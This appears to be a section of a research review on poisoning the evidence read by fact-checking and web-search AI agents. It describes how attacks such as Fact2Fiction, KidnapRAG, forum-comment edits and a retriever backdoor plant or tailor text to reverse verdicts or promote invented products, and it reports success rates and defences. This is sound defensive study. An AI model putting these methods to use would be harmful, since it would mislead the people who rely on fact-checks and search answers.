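PoisonedRAG's planted passages repeat the claim and then argue for the wrong verdict. The figures below are percentages for the 8% budget.

| System | Verdict reversed | Other wrong verdict | Still correct | Planted share of retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.4 | 13.2 | 29.4 | 88.1 |
| DEFAME | 42.4 | 11.5 | 46.1 | 83.9 |
| InFact | 45.3 | 18.9 | 35.8 | 63.2 |

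Both agents gave the attacker's verdict less often than the baseline. InFact had 12 points fewer reversals than the baseline but only 6 points more correct verdicts, so part of its advantage came from leaving more claims undecided.

DEFAME did best, although planted text made up almost as large a share of its retrieved material as of the baseline's. It must have retrieved planted text for between about 84% and 100% of claims. If few verdicts were reversed on the other claims, the attack reversed between 42% and 51% of verdicts on the exposed ones. The same calculation gives 57–65% for the baseline, so DEFAME's advantage must come mainly from what happens after retrieval.

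There are several possible reasons for this. He et al. argue that text about the whole claim is of little use for answering narrower questions, and that the agent can check the answers against one another. DEFAME's summaries may also help. The planted share is measured on the search results, but the verdict depends on the running report. The model may reduce ten passages that repeat the same assertion to one sentence in that report, or leave them out.

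DEFAME probably also had more genuine evidence. The baseline reads five passages, so a planted share of 88.1% leaves an average of 0.6 genuine ones. Braun and colleagues found that DEFAME with GPT-4o-mini made about three searches per claim on VERITE, a benchmark of claims about images. With the same number of searches here, it would have retrieved about 15 passages, two or three of them genuine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because InFact did no better than DEFAME, even though it would have retrieved about 18 genuine passages with one search for each of its ten questions. It is unclear which of these reasons matters most, because He and colleagues did not test DEFAME with individual stages removed.

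The agents had a larger advantage against planted instructions that told the language model which verdict to give. At the 8% budget, the instructions reversed 40.0% of the baseline's verdicts, 21.2% of DEFAME's and 13.9% of InFact's. The simplest attack, which for false claims planted only the claim itself, reversed 26.8%, 18.2% and 16.4% respectively, even though planted text made up about half of what the baseline and DEFAME retrieved. A bare assertion therefore usually seems too little to change a language model's verdict, whereas copies of the claim were the most damaging text for Du and colleagues' classifiers.

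Plain disinformation passages argue for the wrong verdict but don't open with a copy of the claim. The agents' advantage against these passages depended on the budget. The figures are percentages of verdicts reversed.

| Budget | Baseline | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25.7 | 24.5 | 31.8 |
| 2% | 38.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 |
| 4% | 50.9 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| 8% | 56.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 |

At a 1% budget, DEFAME did about as well as the baseline and InFact did worse. The 6-point difference could be chance with about 270 claims per system, but it could also be because asking many questions gives a few planted items more chances to be read. Planted text made up 52.2% of the baseline's results, or between two and three passages, and only 20.5% of InFact's. If InFact retrieved 50 passages, that is about ten, and since the attacker planted only eight items, some must have appeared for more than one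 question. With larger budgets, planted text crowds out the baseline's genuine evidence, while the agents still find some.

### Text written for the questions

He and colleagues designed their attack, Fact2Fiction, on the assumption that the target will split the claim into questions. The attacker's language model writes up to ten questions of its own, chooses false answers consistent with one another, and produces short passages to support each answer. It words the passages to match searches that a fact-checker might make. The attacker needs no access to the agent's code, retriever or language model, but does use the agent's published justification for its original verdict.

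| Attack | Budget | Baseline | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 1% | 42.4 | 33.5 | 35.8 |
| Fact2Fiction | 1% | 43.4 | 42.4 | 46.0 |
| PoisonedRAG | 8% | 57.4 | 42.4 | 45.3 |
| Fact2Fiction | 8% | 65.7 | 63.6 | 59.9 |

The differences here are again in percentage points of verdicts reversed. At 8%, DEFAME's advantage over the baseline shrank from 15 points to 2, and InFact's from 12 to 6. At 1%, DEFAME was only 1 point better than the baseline, and InFact was nearly 3 points worse. About 16 of the attack's planted items per claim against DEFAME, and 8 against InFact, did roughly as much damage as 130 of PoisonedRAG's.

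The agents lost their advantage mostly because the planted passages matched their searches. In one variant, the passages opened with a copy of the claim instead of a likely search query. At 8%, the attack's success rate fell by 14 points against DEFAME and 12 against InFact, but by only 4 against the baseline, which searches for the claim anyway. The attacker and the agents both used GPT-4o-mini, so their questions may have been unusually similar. The attack doesn't seem to have depended on this, though. Against DEFAME at 8%, it succeeded 61.0% of the time when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the planted text and 70.6% when DeepSeek-V3 did.

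Splitting the claim therefore gives moderate protection against an attacker who targets the claim as a whole, reducing reversals by about a quarter at the largest budget. It does little to prevent reversals when the attacker anticipates the questions, which any capable language model can help with, but it does preserve more correct verdicts. Under Fact2Fiction at 8%, DEFAME was still correct on 25.3% of the claims and InFact on 23.0%, compared with 14.7% for the baseline, which was more often undecided on the rest.

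Changing the language model prevented far more reversals than splitting the claim did. At 8%, Fact2Fiction reversed 63.6% of DEFAME's verdicts with GPT-4o-mini, but about 46% with Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. At 1%, the rate fell from 42.4% to about 25%. The attack still worked on all three models, which He and colleagues cite as evidence that it works on any model. They didn't test the baseline with the other two models, so splitting might help more with a stronger model.

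The results may also understate the danger for recent claims. AVeriTeC's claims date from 2021 or earlier, and GPT-4o's training data probably included many of them along with their published verdicts. Braun and colleagues found that GPT-4o classified 62.1% of them correctly without any evidence. On newer claims, fact-checked after its training data ended, its accuracy was only 35.2%, while DEFAME with the same model and live searches reached 69.7%. GPT-4o-mini may likewise have memorized some of the AVeriTeC verdicts, which would have reduced the effect of the planted text.

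Small differences between the rates deserve caution. He and colleagues report a 33.5% success rate for PoisonedRAG against DEFAME at the 1% budget in their main results, but 25.2% in an appendix for what appears to be the same test. This 8.3-point gap is nearly as large as Fact2Fiction's reported advantage of 8.9 points in that test.

### What a published justification gives away

Fact-checkers usually explain their verdicts. DEFAME's explanation summarises the main findings and links to the evidence. Human raters found that its reports supported DEFAME's verdicts better than GPT-4o's unaided explanations supported its own. An attacker can submit a claim, read the explanation and learn which piece of evidence decided the verdict.

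He and colleagues give the example of a false claim that New Zealand's Food Bill bans gardening. The system rejects the claim because the bill affirms people's right to grow food for their own use. A planted passage that merely says the bill restricts gardening doesn't address this reason. An attacker who has read the system's explanation can contradict the reason directly, for example by inventing registration rules that would limit private gardening. The attacker can also learn from the explanation which questions matter, and can ignore public reaction to the bill because it had little bearing on the verdict.

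He and colleagues tested these two uses of the explanation separately. The figures below show how many percentage points the attack's success rate fell when they removed each one.

| Use of the explanation | DEFAME, 1% | InFact, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the stated reasons | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| Planting more text for the important questions | 7.8 | 12.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

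Knowing which questions mattered helped the attacker most when there were few planted items. Eight items can't cover ten questions, so an attacker who spreads them evenly may miss the decisive one. With 16 items, each question can have at least one, and the benefit of knowing which questions mattered dropped from 12.4 points to 1.9 against InFact.

Hiding the explanations would therefore make small attacks harder, but it is probably not worthwhile, because readers would lose their means of checking the verdict. An attacker can often guess the decisive question from the claim, or find it in a human fact-checker's article about the same rumour. With either use of the explanation removed, the attack still reversed at least a third of the verdicts at 1%. He and colleagues did not test an attacker who did not use the explanation at all, so the full benefit of hiding it is unknown.

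When DEFAME searches the live web, it ignores pages published after the claim first appeared, which might interfere with this kind of attack. Braun and colleagues introduced the rule to stop the system from finding the answer in later articles, but an attacker who waits for the explanation before writing would also have to get around it, by backdating the text or adding it to an older page. The experiment by He and colleagues did not test the rule's effect, because it inserted planted items directly into stored collections. The rule would also exclude genuine corrections published after the claim, which a working fact-checker would want to read.

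### Paraphrasing, clustering and perplexity

He and colleagues tested three existing defences. For two of them they measured how often attacks succeeded at the 1% budget.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, DEFAME | PoisonedRAG, InFact | Fact2Fiction, DEFAME | Fact2Fiction, InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 35.8 | 42.4 | 46.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 34.2 | 35.4 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Clustering | 10.0 | 13.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 |

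In the paraphrasing test, the attacker tailored the planted evidence to the original claim, and the system checked a reworded version. Rewording the claim had almost no effect on PoisonedRAG's success and lowered Fact2Fiction's by 3 to 7 points. All the systems use dense retrieval, and a paraphrase normally leads to much the same questions.

Following TrustRAG, the clustering defence splits the results of each search into two groups. It removes the more tightly packed one, on the assumption that planted passages resemble one another. PoisonedRAG's passages fit this assumption because they all begin with the same claim. The filter cut their share of DEFAME's retrieved passages from 65.6% to 13.4%. Fact2Fiction's passages address different questions and are more varied, and their share fell only from 64.8% to 46.2%.

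Clustering prevented about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so He and colleagues are too harsh in concluding that existing defences are ineffective against Fact2Fiction. It is not entirely clear how clustering did this. On InFact, reversals fell from 46.0% to 26.6%, although the planted share fell only from 25.4% to 21.4%. Clustering may have removed planted text mainly from the searches that mattered most.

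Clustering may also remove honest evidence. With the filter in place, PoisonedRAG reversed only 10.0% of DEFAME's verdicts, but another 25.3% became undecided, up from 14.1% without it. He and colleagues don't report how the filter affects accuracy when nothing is planted. Genuine reports of the same event also resemble one another, so the filter could reduce accuracy considerably. They also tested it only at the smallest budget. At 8%, Fact2Fiction's text made up 95.1% of DEFAME's results, and both groups would usually consist mostly of planted passages.

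Filters that rely on the majority, such as GLAD from Qazi and colleagues, would face a similar problem. Planted text made up about 65% of what DEFAME retrieved at the 1% budget, so the majority could easily be the attacker's.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and a filter can use it to discard passages that read unnaturally. He and colleagues compared the perplexity of planted and clean passages and found that the two ranges overlapped substantially. A filter strict enough to catch most of Fact2Fiction's text would therefore discard much of the clean evidence. They did not run such a filter, so its success rate is unknown. The 2025 version of the paper attributes the scores to OpenAI's cl100k, a scheme for dividing text into tokens that can't produce perplexity scores. The peer-reviewed version (2026) lists GPT-2 as the model instead.

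### Later work on fact-checking agents

In their 2025 survey of attacks on automated fact-checking, Liu and colleagues describe Fact2Fiction as the first attack aimed at agents. No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with newer language models or tested the attack against a defence designed for such agents. The design that Fact2Fiction targets is still current. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), which adds human experts' methods to a fact-checking agent, uses DEFAME as its main comparison and calls it the best system that needs no additional training.

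A later paper, *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026), questions how realistic planted evidence is as a threat. It attacks web-searching fact-checkers by rewording the claim and leaves the evidence unchanged. It argues that attacks on evidence often require strong control over the sources, which is hard to achieve on the open web. This objection is fair for the larger budgets, because placing 66 items among the best search results for one claim would be difficult, and an experiment that inserts them directly avoids that difficulty. The objection is weaker for the smaller budgets, because AVeriTeC's collections draw on almost 400,000 sources, including sites where anyone can post.

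In *GPE*, Wang and colleagues compare four methods, one of which checks individual facts separately. But all four receive the same documents, so the benchmark can't show whether asking narrower questions helps a system find better evidence.

Proposals for defending these systems focus on where the evidence comes from. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) finds existing defences insufficient against several kinds of planted evidence, including attacks that need only one document. Wu and colleagues call for systems that track the origin of each passage. DEFAME relies on the search engine to rank trustworthy pages highly and on using varied sources, but does not rate the sources itself. Braun and colleagues suggest adding outside credibility ratings.

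Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that AI agents in general should seek independent confirmation of what they read and consider how trustworthy the source is, because defences that look for hidden commands miss text that is simply false. He proposes automated fact-checking for this. But a fact-checker that searches the same collection as the agent may find the same planted text, so it would need sources that the attacker can't easily edit.

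## Search agents on the web: one planted page and many coordinated ones

Agents that search the open web have no fixed collection to defend. Anyone can publish a web page, and anyone can edit pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. An agent may run dozens of searches for one question. Each additional search may return a planted page, but it may also return honest pages that contradict it. The experiments use product recommendations, question answering and general web queries, so none directly measures a fact-checker's verdicts.

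### How exposure adds up over several searches

Suppose that each search has the same probability $p$ of returning a planted page and that the searches are independent. All $n$ searches miss the page with probability $(1-p)^n$, so exposure is

$$E_n=1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 10%, exposure is 27% after three searches and 72% after twelve.

Repeated searching does not raise the average planted share of what agents read. Suppose each search returns five results, one of which is planted whenever the search finds the page. One search then returns an average of 0.1 planted results out of 5, and twelve searches return 1.2 out of 60, which is 2% in both cases. After one search, an exposed agent has one planted result among five, or 20%. After twelve, an exposed agent has an average of 1.7 (1.2 divided by 0.72, the share of agents exposed) among 60, or 2.8%. Repeated searching therefore exposes more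 agents, but planted text makes up a smaller share of what the exposed agents read.

Real searches are not independent, mainly because searches on the same subject tend to return the same pages. In the extreme case, a planted page ranks high for every query about one claim in ten and for no query about the others. The average $p$ is still 10%, but exposure stays at 10% after twelve searches. If $p$ is 20% for half the claims and zero for the rest, exposure reaches 47%. Whenever $p$ varies between claims, applying the formula to the average $p$ overstates exposure.

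Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found a lot of this overlap. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents that search repeatedly and write a report with citations. One of these, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions that compared products. For each agent and topic, the researchers then chose the user-written page that came up most often as the attacker's target. OmniThink, which retrieved 5.9 distinct pages per question, received the target page in 57% of runs. STORM retrieved 28.4 pages per question and received its target in 76%. If every additional page had been an independent chance, OmniThink's rate would imply about 98% for STORM. (The comparison is rough, because the two agents often had different target pages.)

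The product-recommendation test by Bi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. With the standard prompt, their ten agents made between 5.4 and 11.8 tool calls (searches and opened pages) per query. Yet 16 of the 20 published success rates for their simplest attack are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that most of the agents were exposed on exactly 64 of the 120 queries. If so, exposure depended on the query and hardly at all on how long an agent searched.

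An agent's own decisions also break the assumption of independence. Many agents stop once they have an answer, so $n$ isn't fixed. A planted page that shapes the next query can increase the amount of planted text the agent retrieves later. It can't change whether the agent is exposed at all, because the agent has already been exposed by then.

### One bad site in the first search

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures what happens after exposure by inserting a single unreliable website into real Google results. Its 300 test cases are split evenly among five risks: misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and hidden instructions to the language model. A language model wrote each site, and the researchers placed it after the top five genuine results of the agent's first search, so every agent was exposed. Any later searches returned only genuine pages. The success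 rate is the share of all runs in which another language model judged that the answer had the intended harmful effect.

They compared three designs. The fixed workflow searches once, using the user's exact words. In tool calling, the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The deep research design splits the question, reviews what it has found and can run up to three rounds of two searches each. The figures below are success rates in per cent for GPT-4.1-mini, which had the highest rate of any model in the fixed workflow.

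| Design | All five risks | Misinformation | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 90.5 | 96.7 | 88.9 |
| Tool calling | 77.8 | 90.6 | 79.4 |
| Deep research | 57.4 | 77.2 | 9.4 |

The deep research design stopped most of the hidden instructions but still repeated misinformation in more than three quarters of runs. An overall score would therefore overstate how well the design works for fact-checking. A false statement about a recent event is harder to spot than instructions to a language model, which look out of place on a web page.

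The choice of model mattered more than the design. Across 17 models, the average rate fell from 63.1% with the fixed workflow to 49.3% with tool calling. With tool calling, rates ranged from 77.8% for GPT-4.1-mini to 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Dong and colleagues call the safest configuration they tested. Models that reason before answering generally did better. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranges are better evidence of how much models can differ than of how current products perform.

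The absolute rates also depend partly on how the researchers selected the cases. They kept a case only if Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave the harmful answer with the site present but not without it. This removes cases that could never have worked, but also favours sites that mislead weaker models. On the other hand, they didn't ask for persuasive text, and they placed the site last in the list.

More searching clearly reduced the damage in this test. The researchers limited GPT-4.1-mini to three, six or nine searches, and either let it stop early or made it use them all. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

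| Design | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, free to stop | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Tool calling, must use all | 49.9 | 43.7 | 36.7 |
| Deep research, free to stop | 63.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| Deep research, must use all | 59.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

Raising the search limit did not make the tool-calling agent safer when it could stop early, because it usually stopped before reaching the limit. When it had to use every search, it was safer than the deep research design with the same number of searches. Most of deep research's apparent advantage therefore came from searching more, rather than from how it organised the work.

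But in this test, additional searches could return only genuine pages. After three searches, the planted page was one of about 16 results, and after nine, one of about 46. The experiment measures the dilution of a single planted page, so it can't show what happens when the attacker also has a page in the later searches.

Search results can include unreliable text that no attacker planted. Dong and colleagues traced 380 of 8,933 sampled top-ranked search results (4.3%) to content farms and similar sites. Giving an agent access to search changed its yes-or-no answers to 46 of 1,000 health questions, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

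### A few words on a page that agents already read

An attacker on the open web can't insert a site into Google's results at will, so Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov have the attacker add a comment to a page that agents already retrieve. They simulated the edit without changing any live page. Only when an agent's search returned the target page did their software add about 13 words to the short extract shown with the result. These words promoted an invented product, service or business. The attack succeeded if the finished report named the invented entity, and no report named it unless the agent had been shown the added text.

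All three agents used GPT-4o-mini. The second set of figures is for an attacker who edits every page of the forum community retrieved most often for a topic, a far more conspicuous attack.

| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page: exposure | 76.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| One page: success given exposure | 48.6% | 50.6% | 37.8% |
| One page: attack success | 37.1% | 30.7% | 21.7% |
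| Whole community: exposure | 90.3% | 66.7% | 86.4% |
| Whole community: success given exposure | 56.9% | 61.0% | 23.1% |
| Whole community: attack success | 51.4% | 40.7% | 20.0% |

Editing the whole community raised OmniThink's exposure by 29 points, but attack success fell slightly. For each section of its report, OmniThink passes only the three most similar text chunks to the language model, so many of the additional planted comments may not have reached the model. Attack success rose by 10 to 14 points for STORM and Co-STORM, which have no such filter within a page.

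The amount of planted text made little difference. In a second test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. Planted text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of everything they retrieved, yet success given exposure was still 52.5% for Co-STORM, 40.6% for STORM and 29.7% for OmniThink. Dilution protected these agents far less than it protected those in *SafeSearch* or the agent Korn tested on a closed collection.

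The task probably explains much of this difference. A report on Mexican restaurants near Austin lists several, so an agent can add an invented one without dropping any real ones, and no honest page says that the invented one doesn't exist. A fact-checker has to choose one verdict, and for many false claims it can find pages that contradict them. The results are more relevant to claims on which nothing reliable has yet appeared. Even among recommendations, success varied by topic. Given exposure, invented alternatives to a roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but invented cryptocurrency investments appeared in only 0–30%.

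After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of forums on medical supplements reported similar attacks. The researchers then simulated an attack on Co-STORM with 460 questions about supplements. These questions were more varied than the earlier ones, and only 21.5% of the reports were exposed. The agent still recommended a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, which is 10% of the total and 46.5% of those exposed.

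The study didn't attack commercial products, because this would have meant publishing false text on the live web. Instead, it counted citations to user-written pages, which made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's. This suggests that Gemini is more open to the attack, although an agent can also use text from a page without citing it.

Blocking user-written sites altogether would stop these edits. In a test on Co-STORM, blocking eight such sites lowered the reports' average quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov argue that the score does not measure the loss of first-hand experience, which is plausible for restaurant tips. A fact-checker would lose less, because it seldom needs a forum comment to settle a claim.

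### One planted result in every search

In *SafeSearch*, the attacker's content appears once, and in the forum attack it appears each time a popular page comes up. An attack called Breadcrumbing adds one result to every search. Its main finding, as summarised in the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that the attack succeeds significantly more often when the attacker can add one result to each query and make these results support one another. A single planted page is often diluted because agents follow up on what they read and compare sources.

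If each search returns five results, a single planted page makes up 20% of what the agent has read after one search and 1.7% after twelve. With one planted result in every search, the share stays at 20%. In general, $T$ planted results spread over $n$ searches that return $k$ results each make up a share of $T/(nk)$, which shrinks as $n$ grows if $T$ is fixed. If the attacker instead has $m$ results in each search, the share is $m/k$ for any $n$. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend counting an attacker's budget per search round instead of in total. Twelve planted pages could be a weak or a strong attack, depending on whether one search returns all of them or twelve searches return one each.

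*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tested an extreme case of this persistence in question answering. The attacker had tampered with the retriever's training so that a hidden trigger made it promote one chosen document. For at least 99.8% of the questions with the trigger, that document appeared among the three results of every search, although the agent kept changing its queries. The agent's F1 score fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, despite about one extra round of searching on average. The promoted document was an ordinary article about Pavia Cathedral, so the loss came from distracting the agent and displacing genuine results. A false document on the right subject might have done more damage.

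Appearing in every search is difficult for an attacker who doesn't control places in the search results. The survey lists Breadcrumbing among attacks that require such control, for example through advertising slots, a compromised search service or a malicious search tool. An attacker who can only publish pages has to predict the queries, as Fact2Fiction did by writing passages for the questions that a fact-checking agent was likely to ask. An attacker doesn't always need to appear in every search, though. In Salesforce's experiment, one planted document was usually enough, probably because the questions were so hard that later searches rarely found the right answer.

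### Redirecting an agent's next search

A planted page can also lead the agent to search for something else. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that plants several kinds of documents. The first kind matches the agent's early searches and directs it to an unrelated subject that only the attacker has written about. Further documents on that subject keep the agent searching within the attacker's material, and the last one supplies the answer. These later documents don't have to compete with genuine pages, because none exist on the invented subject.

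The tests used question answering with two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, each with two language models. Every attack planted the same number of documents per observed search query and used the same method to get them retrieved. The figures are the percentages of HotpotQA questions for which the attacker's answer appeared in the output.

| Agent and model | PoisonedRAG | KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|
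| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 39 |
| ReAct, Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 64 |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 4 | 51 |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 9 | 23 |

On two other datasets, KidnapRAG succeeded on 39–78% of questions and PoisonedRAG on at most 10%. The sequence of documents mattered as well as their content. When Choi and colleagues merged the documents into one, KidnapRAG's success on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 12% for ReAct with Qwen and from 51% to 6% for WebThinker with QwQ.

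They conclude that searching repeatedly protects agents against ordinary planted text but opens them to this kind of redirection. The vulnerability to redirection is well supported, but the protection is less certain because the attacker's answer in these tests was a fixed harmful response unrelated to the question. PoisonedRAG was designed to support plausible false answers, the kind a fact-checker faces, and in its original evaluation it usually misled even an agent that could search repeatedly. Its low success rates here probably reflect how implausible the target answer was more than any protection from repeated searching.

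The last document also contains instructions for what the agent should output, so the attack is closer to planted instructions than to planted evidence. It sometimes had only a modest advantage over other attacks of that kind. Against ReAct with Qwen, KidnapRAG reached 39%, compared with 30% for a combination of simpler planted instructions.

Longer chains of documents usually helped the attacker, up to a point. For WebThinker with QwQ, attack success rose from 19% with no intermediate documents to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. The main results use the best length for each model, so they slightly overstate the success of an attacker who can't try several lengths. The attacker in those tests could also see the agent's searches, as some commercial services allow. When the attacker couldn't see them, success against WebThinker on HotpotQA was 38% with QwQ and 23% with DeepSeek-R1.

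Luo and colleagues tested redirection without any instructions. They invented five products in each of 20 consumer categories and wrote honest reviews in which one product was clearly the best. The attacker planted three pages to promote the third-best product. In one version, the pages only praised it. In another, they introduced an invented quality measure on which it scored highest. The figures show how often the agent's report ranked the promoted product first, averaged over three language models and 100 runs per cell.

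| Planted pages | 18 honest pages per category | 6 honest pages per category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Direct praise | 0% | 6% |
| Direct praise and an instruction to the model | 5% | 1% |
| Invented quality measure | 16% | 28% |

Agents read the pages of direct praise in every run and cited them in at least 99% of runs, but they almost never changed their recommendation because the honest reviews contradicted the praise. No honest page discussed the invented measure, so nothing contradicted it. Agents then searched for it by name in 72% of runs with more honest pages and in 88% of runs with fewer.

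This experiment also compared one search round with three, using 18 honest pages per category and two of the language models. The promoted product came first in 5 of 80 runs after one round and in 10 of 80 after three, and the share of reports that mentioned the invented measure rose from 65% to 95%. The difference in first places could easily be chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the result in *SafeSearch*, where every later search was free of planted text.

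### What agreement is worth when the sources share an author

Agents are often told to check a claim against several sources. Suppose an honest website repeats a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. One such site repeating the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 8, and three sites that repeat it independently multiply the odds by $8^3=512$. But if one attacker wrote all three pages and would have written them whether or not the claim was true, they leave the odds unchanged.

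An agent can't usually tell who wrote a page. Suppose there is a 5% chance, whatever the truth, that a single attacker has written everything the agent finds. Three agreeing pages then multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.05+0.95\times0.8^3}{0.05+0.95\times0.1^3}\approx 10.5$$

instead of 512. A fourth agreeing page lowers the figure to 8.8, since complete agreement is more typical of the attacker than of honest sites. Once there is a realistic chance of coordination, finding out whether two sources are independent is worth more than finding another ten that agree.

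Attackers can make it hard to see that planted pages share an origin. In one attack in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), pages that appear to come from an institution, a news site and a forum support the same claim without referring to one another. In *EcoGEO* (2026), by contrast, a planted entry page written like a buying guide links to several supporting pages, which also refer to one another, so an agent that follows the links keeps finding confirmation.

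Bi and colleagues measured how much the appearance of support helps an attacker. They added 770 planted pages about invented brands to 72,039 real ones and presented the same false claims in three ways: as a bare assertion, as in a forum post; as part of a guide, ranking or review; and with added apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. The first two columns of figures show the share of exposed queries on which the final answer favoured an invented brand, as an unweighted average over the ten agents. The last column shows the share of exposed queries on which agents looked for and opened new evidence about the brand from a page that was not planted.

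| Presentation | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning | Independent check, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 43.4% | 28.6% | 17.1% |
| Guide, ranking or review | 48.0% | 36.2% | 17.1% |
| Apparent corroboration | 51.0% | 38.8% | 17.2% |

The increase is moderate, and not every agent followed it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol with the warning was fooled most often by the second presentation. But agents became much worse at recognising the evidence as unreliable. With the standard prompt, their average score for this fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 2. Each presentation used the same number of planted pages, so the experiment tests the effect of how convincing the support looks rather than how many sites agree.

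The warning raised the rate of independent checks from about 2% to 17%, and this rate was the same for all three presentations. Agents therefore checked just as often when the evidence looked better, but their checks prevented fewer bad recommendations. Among agents that had been warned, had already accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence, 17 of 23 dropped the brand. With so few cases the rate is very uncertain, but the main failure seems to be that agents rarely checked a brand once they had accepted it. Bi and colleagues interpret their results slightly differently, concluding that checking rarely leads to correction.

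Bi and colleagues gave two of the models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, either the full tools for searching in several steps or one search followed by a forced answer. Both models favoured invented brands less often with the full tools, even on queries where they saw planted pages in both setups. They were not reliably better at explaining what was wrong with those pages. They may have favoured fewer invented brands because they found more real ones to recommend, in which case the benefit would shrink on subjects with few genuine pages.

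Luo and colleagues told an agent to distrust measures and rankings that only a few sources mention, and to rely on claims that several independent sources support. Across two language models, this lowered the success rate of the invented quality measure from 20.0% to 8.8%. But the agent also became less likely to recommend anything. Without an attack, it chose the best product in 86.2% of runs instead of 100%, and under attack its rate of correct choices fell from 73.1% to 66.2%. In fact-checking, the equivalent would be more verdicts of "not enough information".

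Luo and colleagues also designed a narrower rule that tracks where an idea came from. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one website has mentioned, the rule marks the pages it finds as depending on that website. A page about the invented measure no longer counts as independent support for the measure's importance. The rule lowered attack success from 20.0% to 15.0% and did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack. But when the attacker introduced the measure on a second website as well, success fell only from 18.8% to 17.5%, because the rule counts websites rather than authors. They suggest looking for links between publishers and comparing page histories and the dates when a claim first appeared, but have not tested these signals. An attacker could imitate some of them by preparing the websites well in advance.
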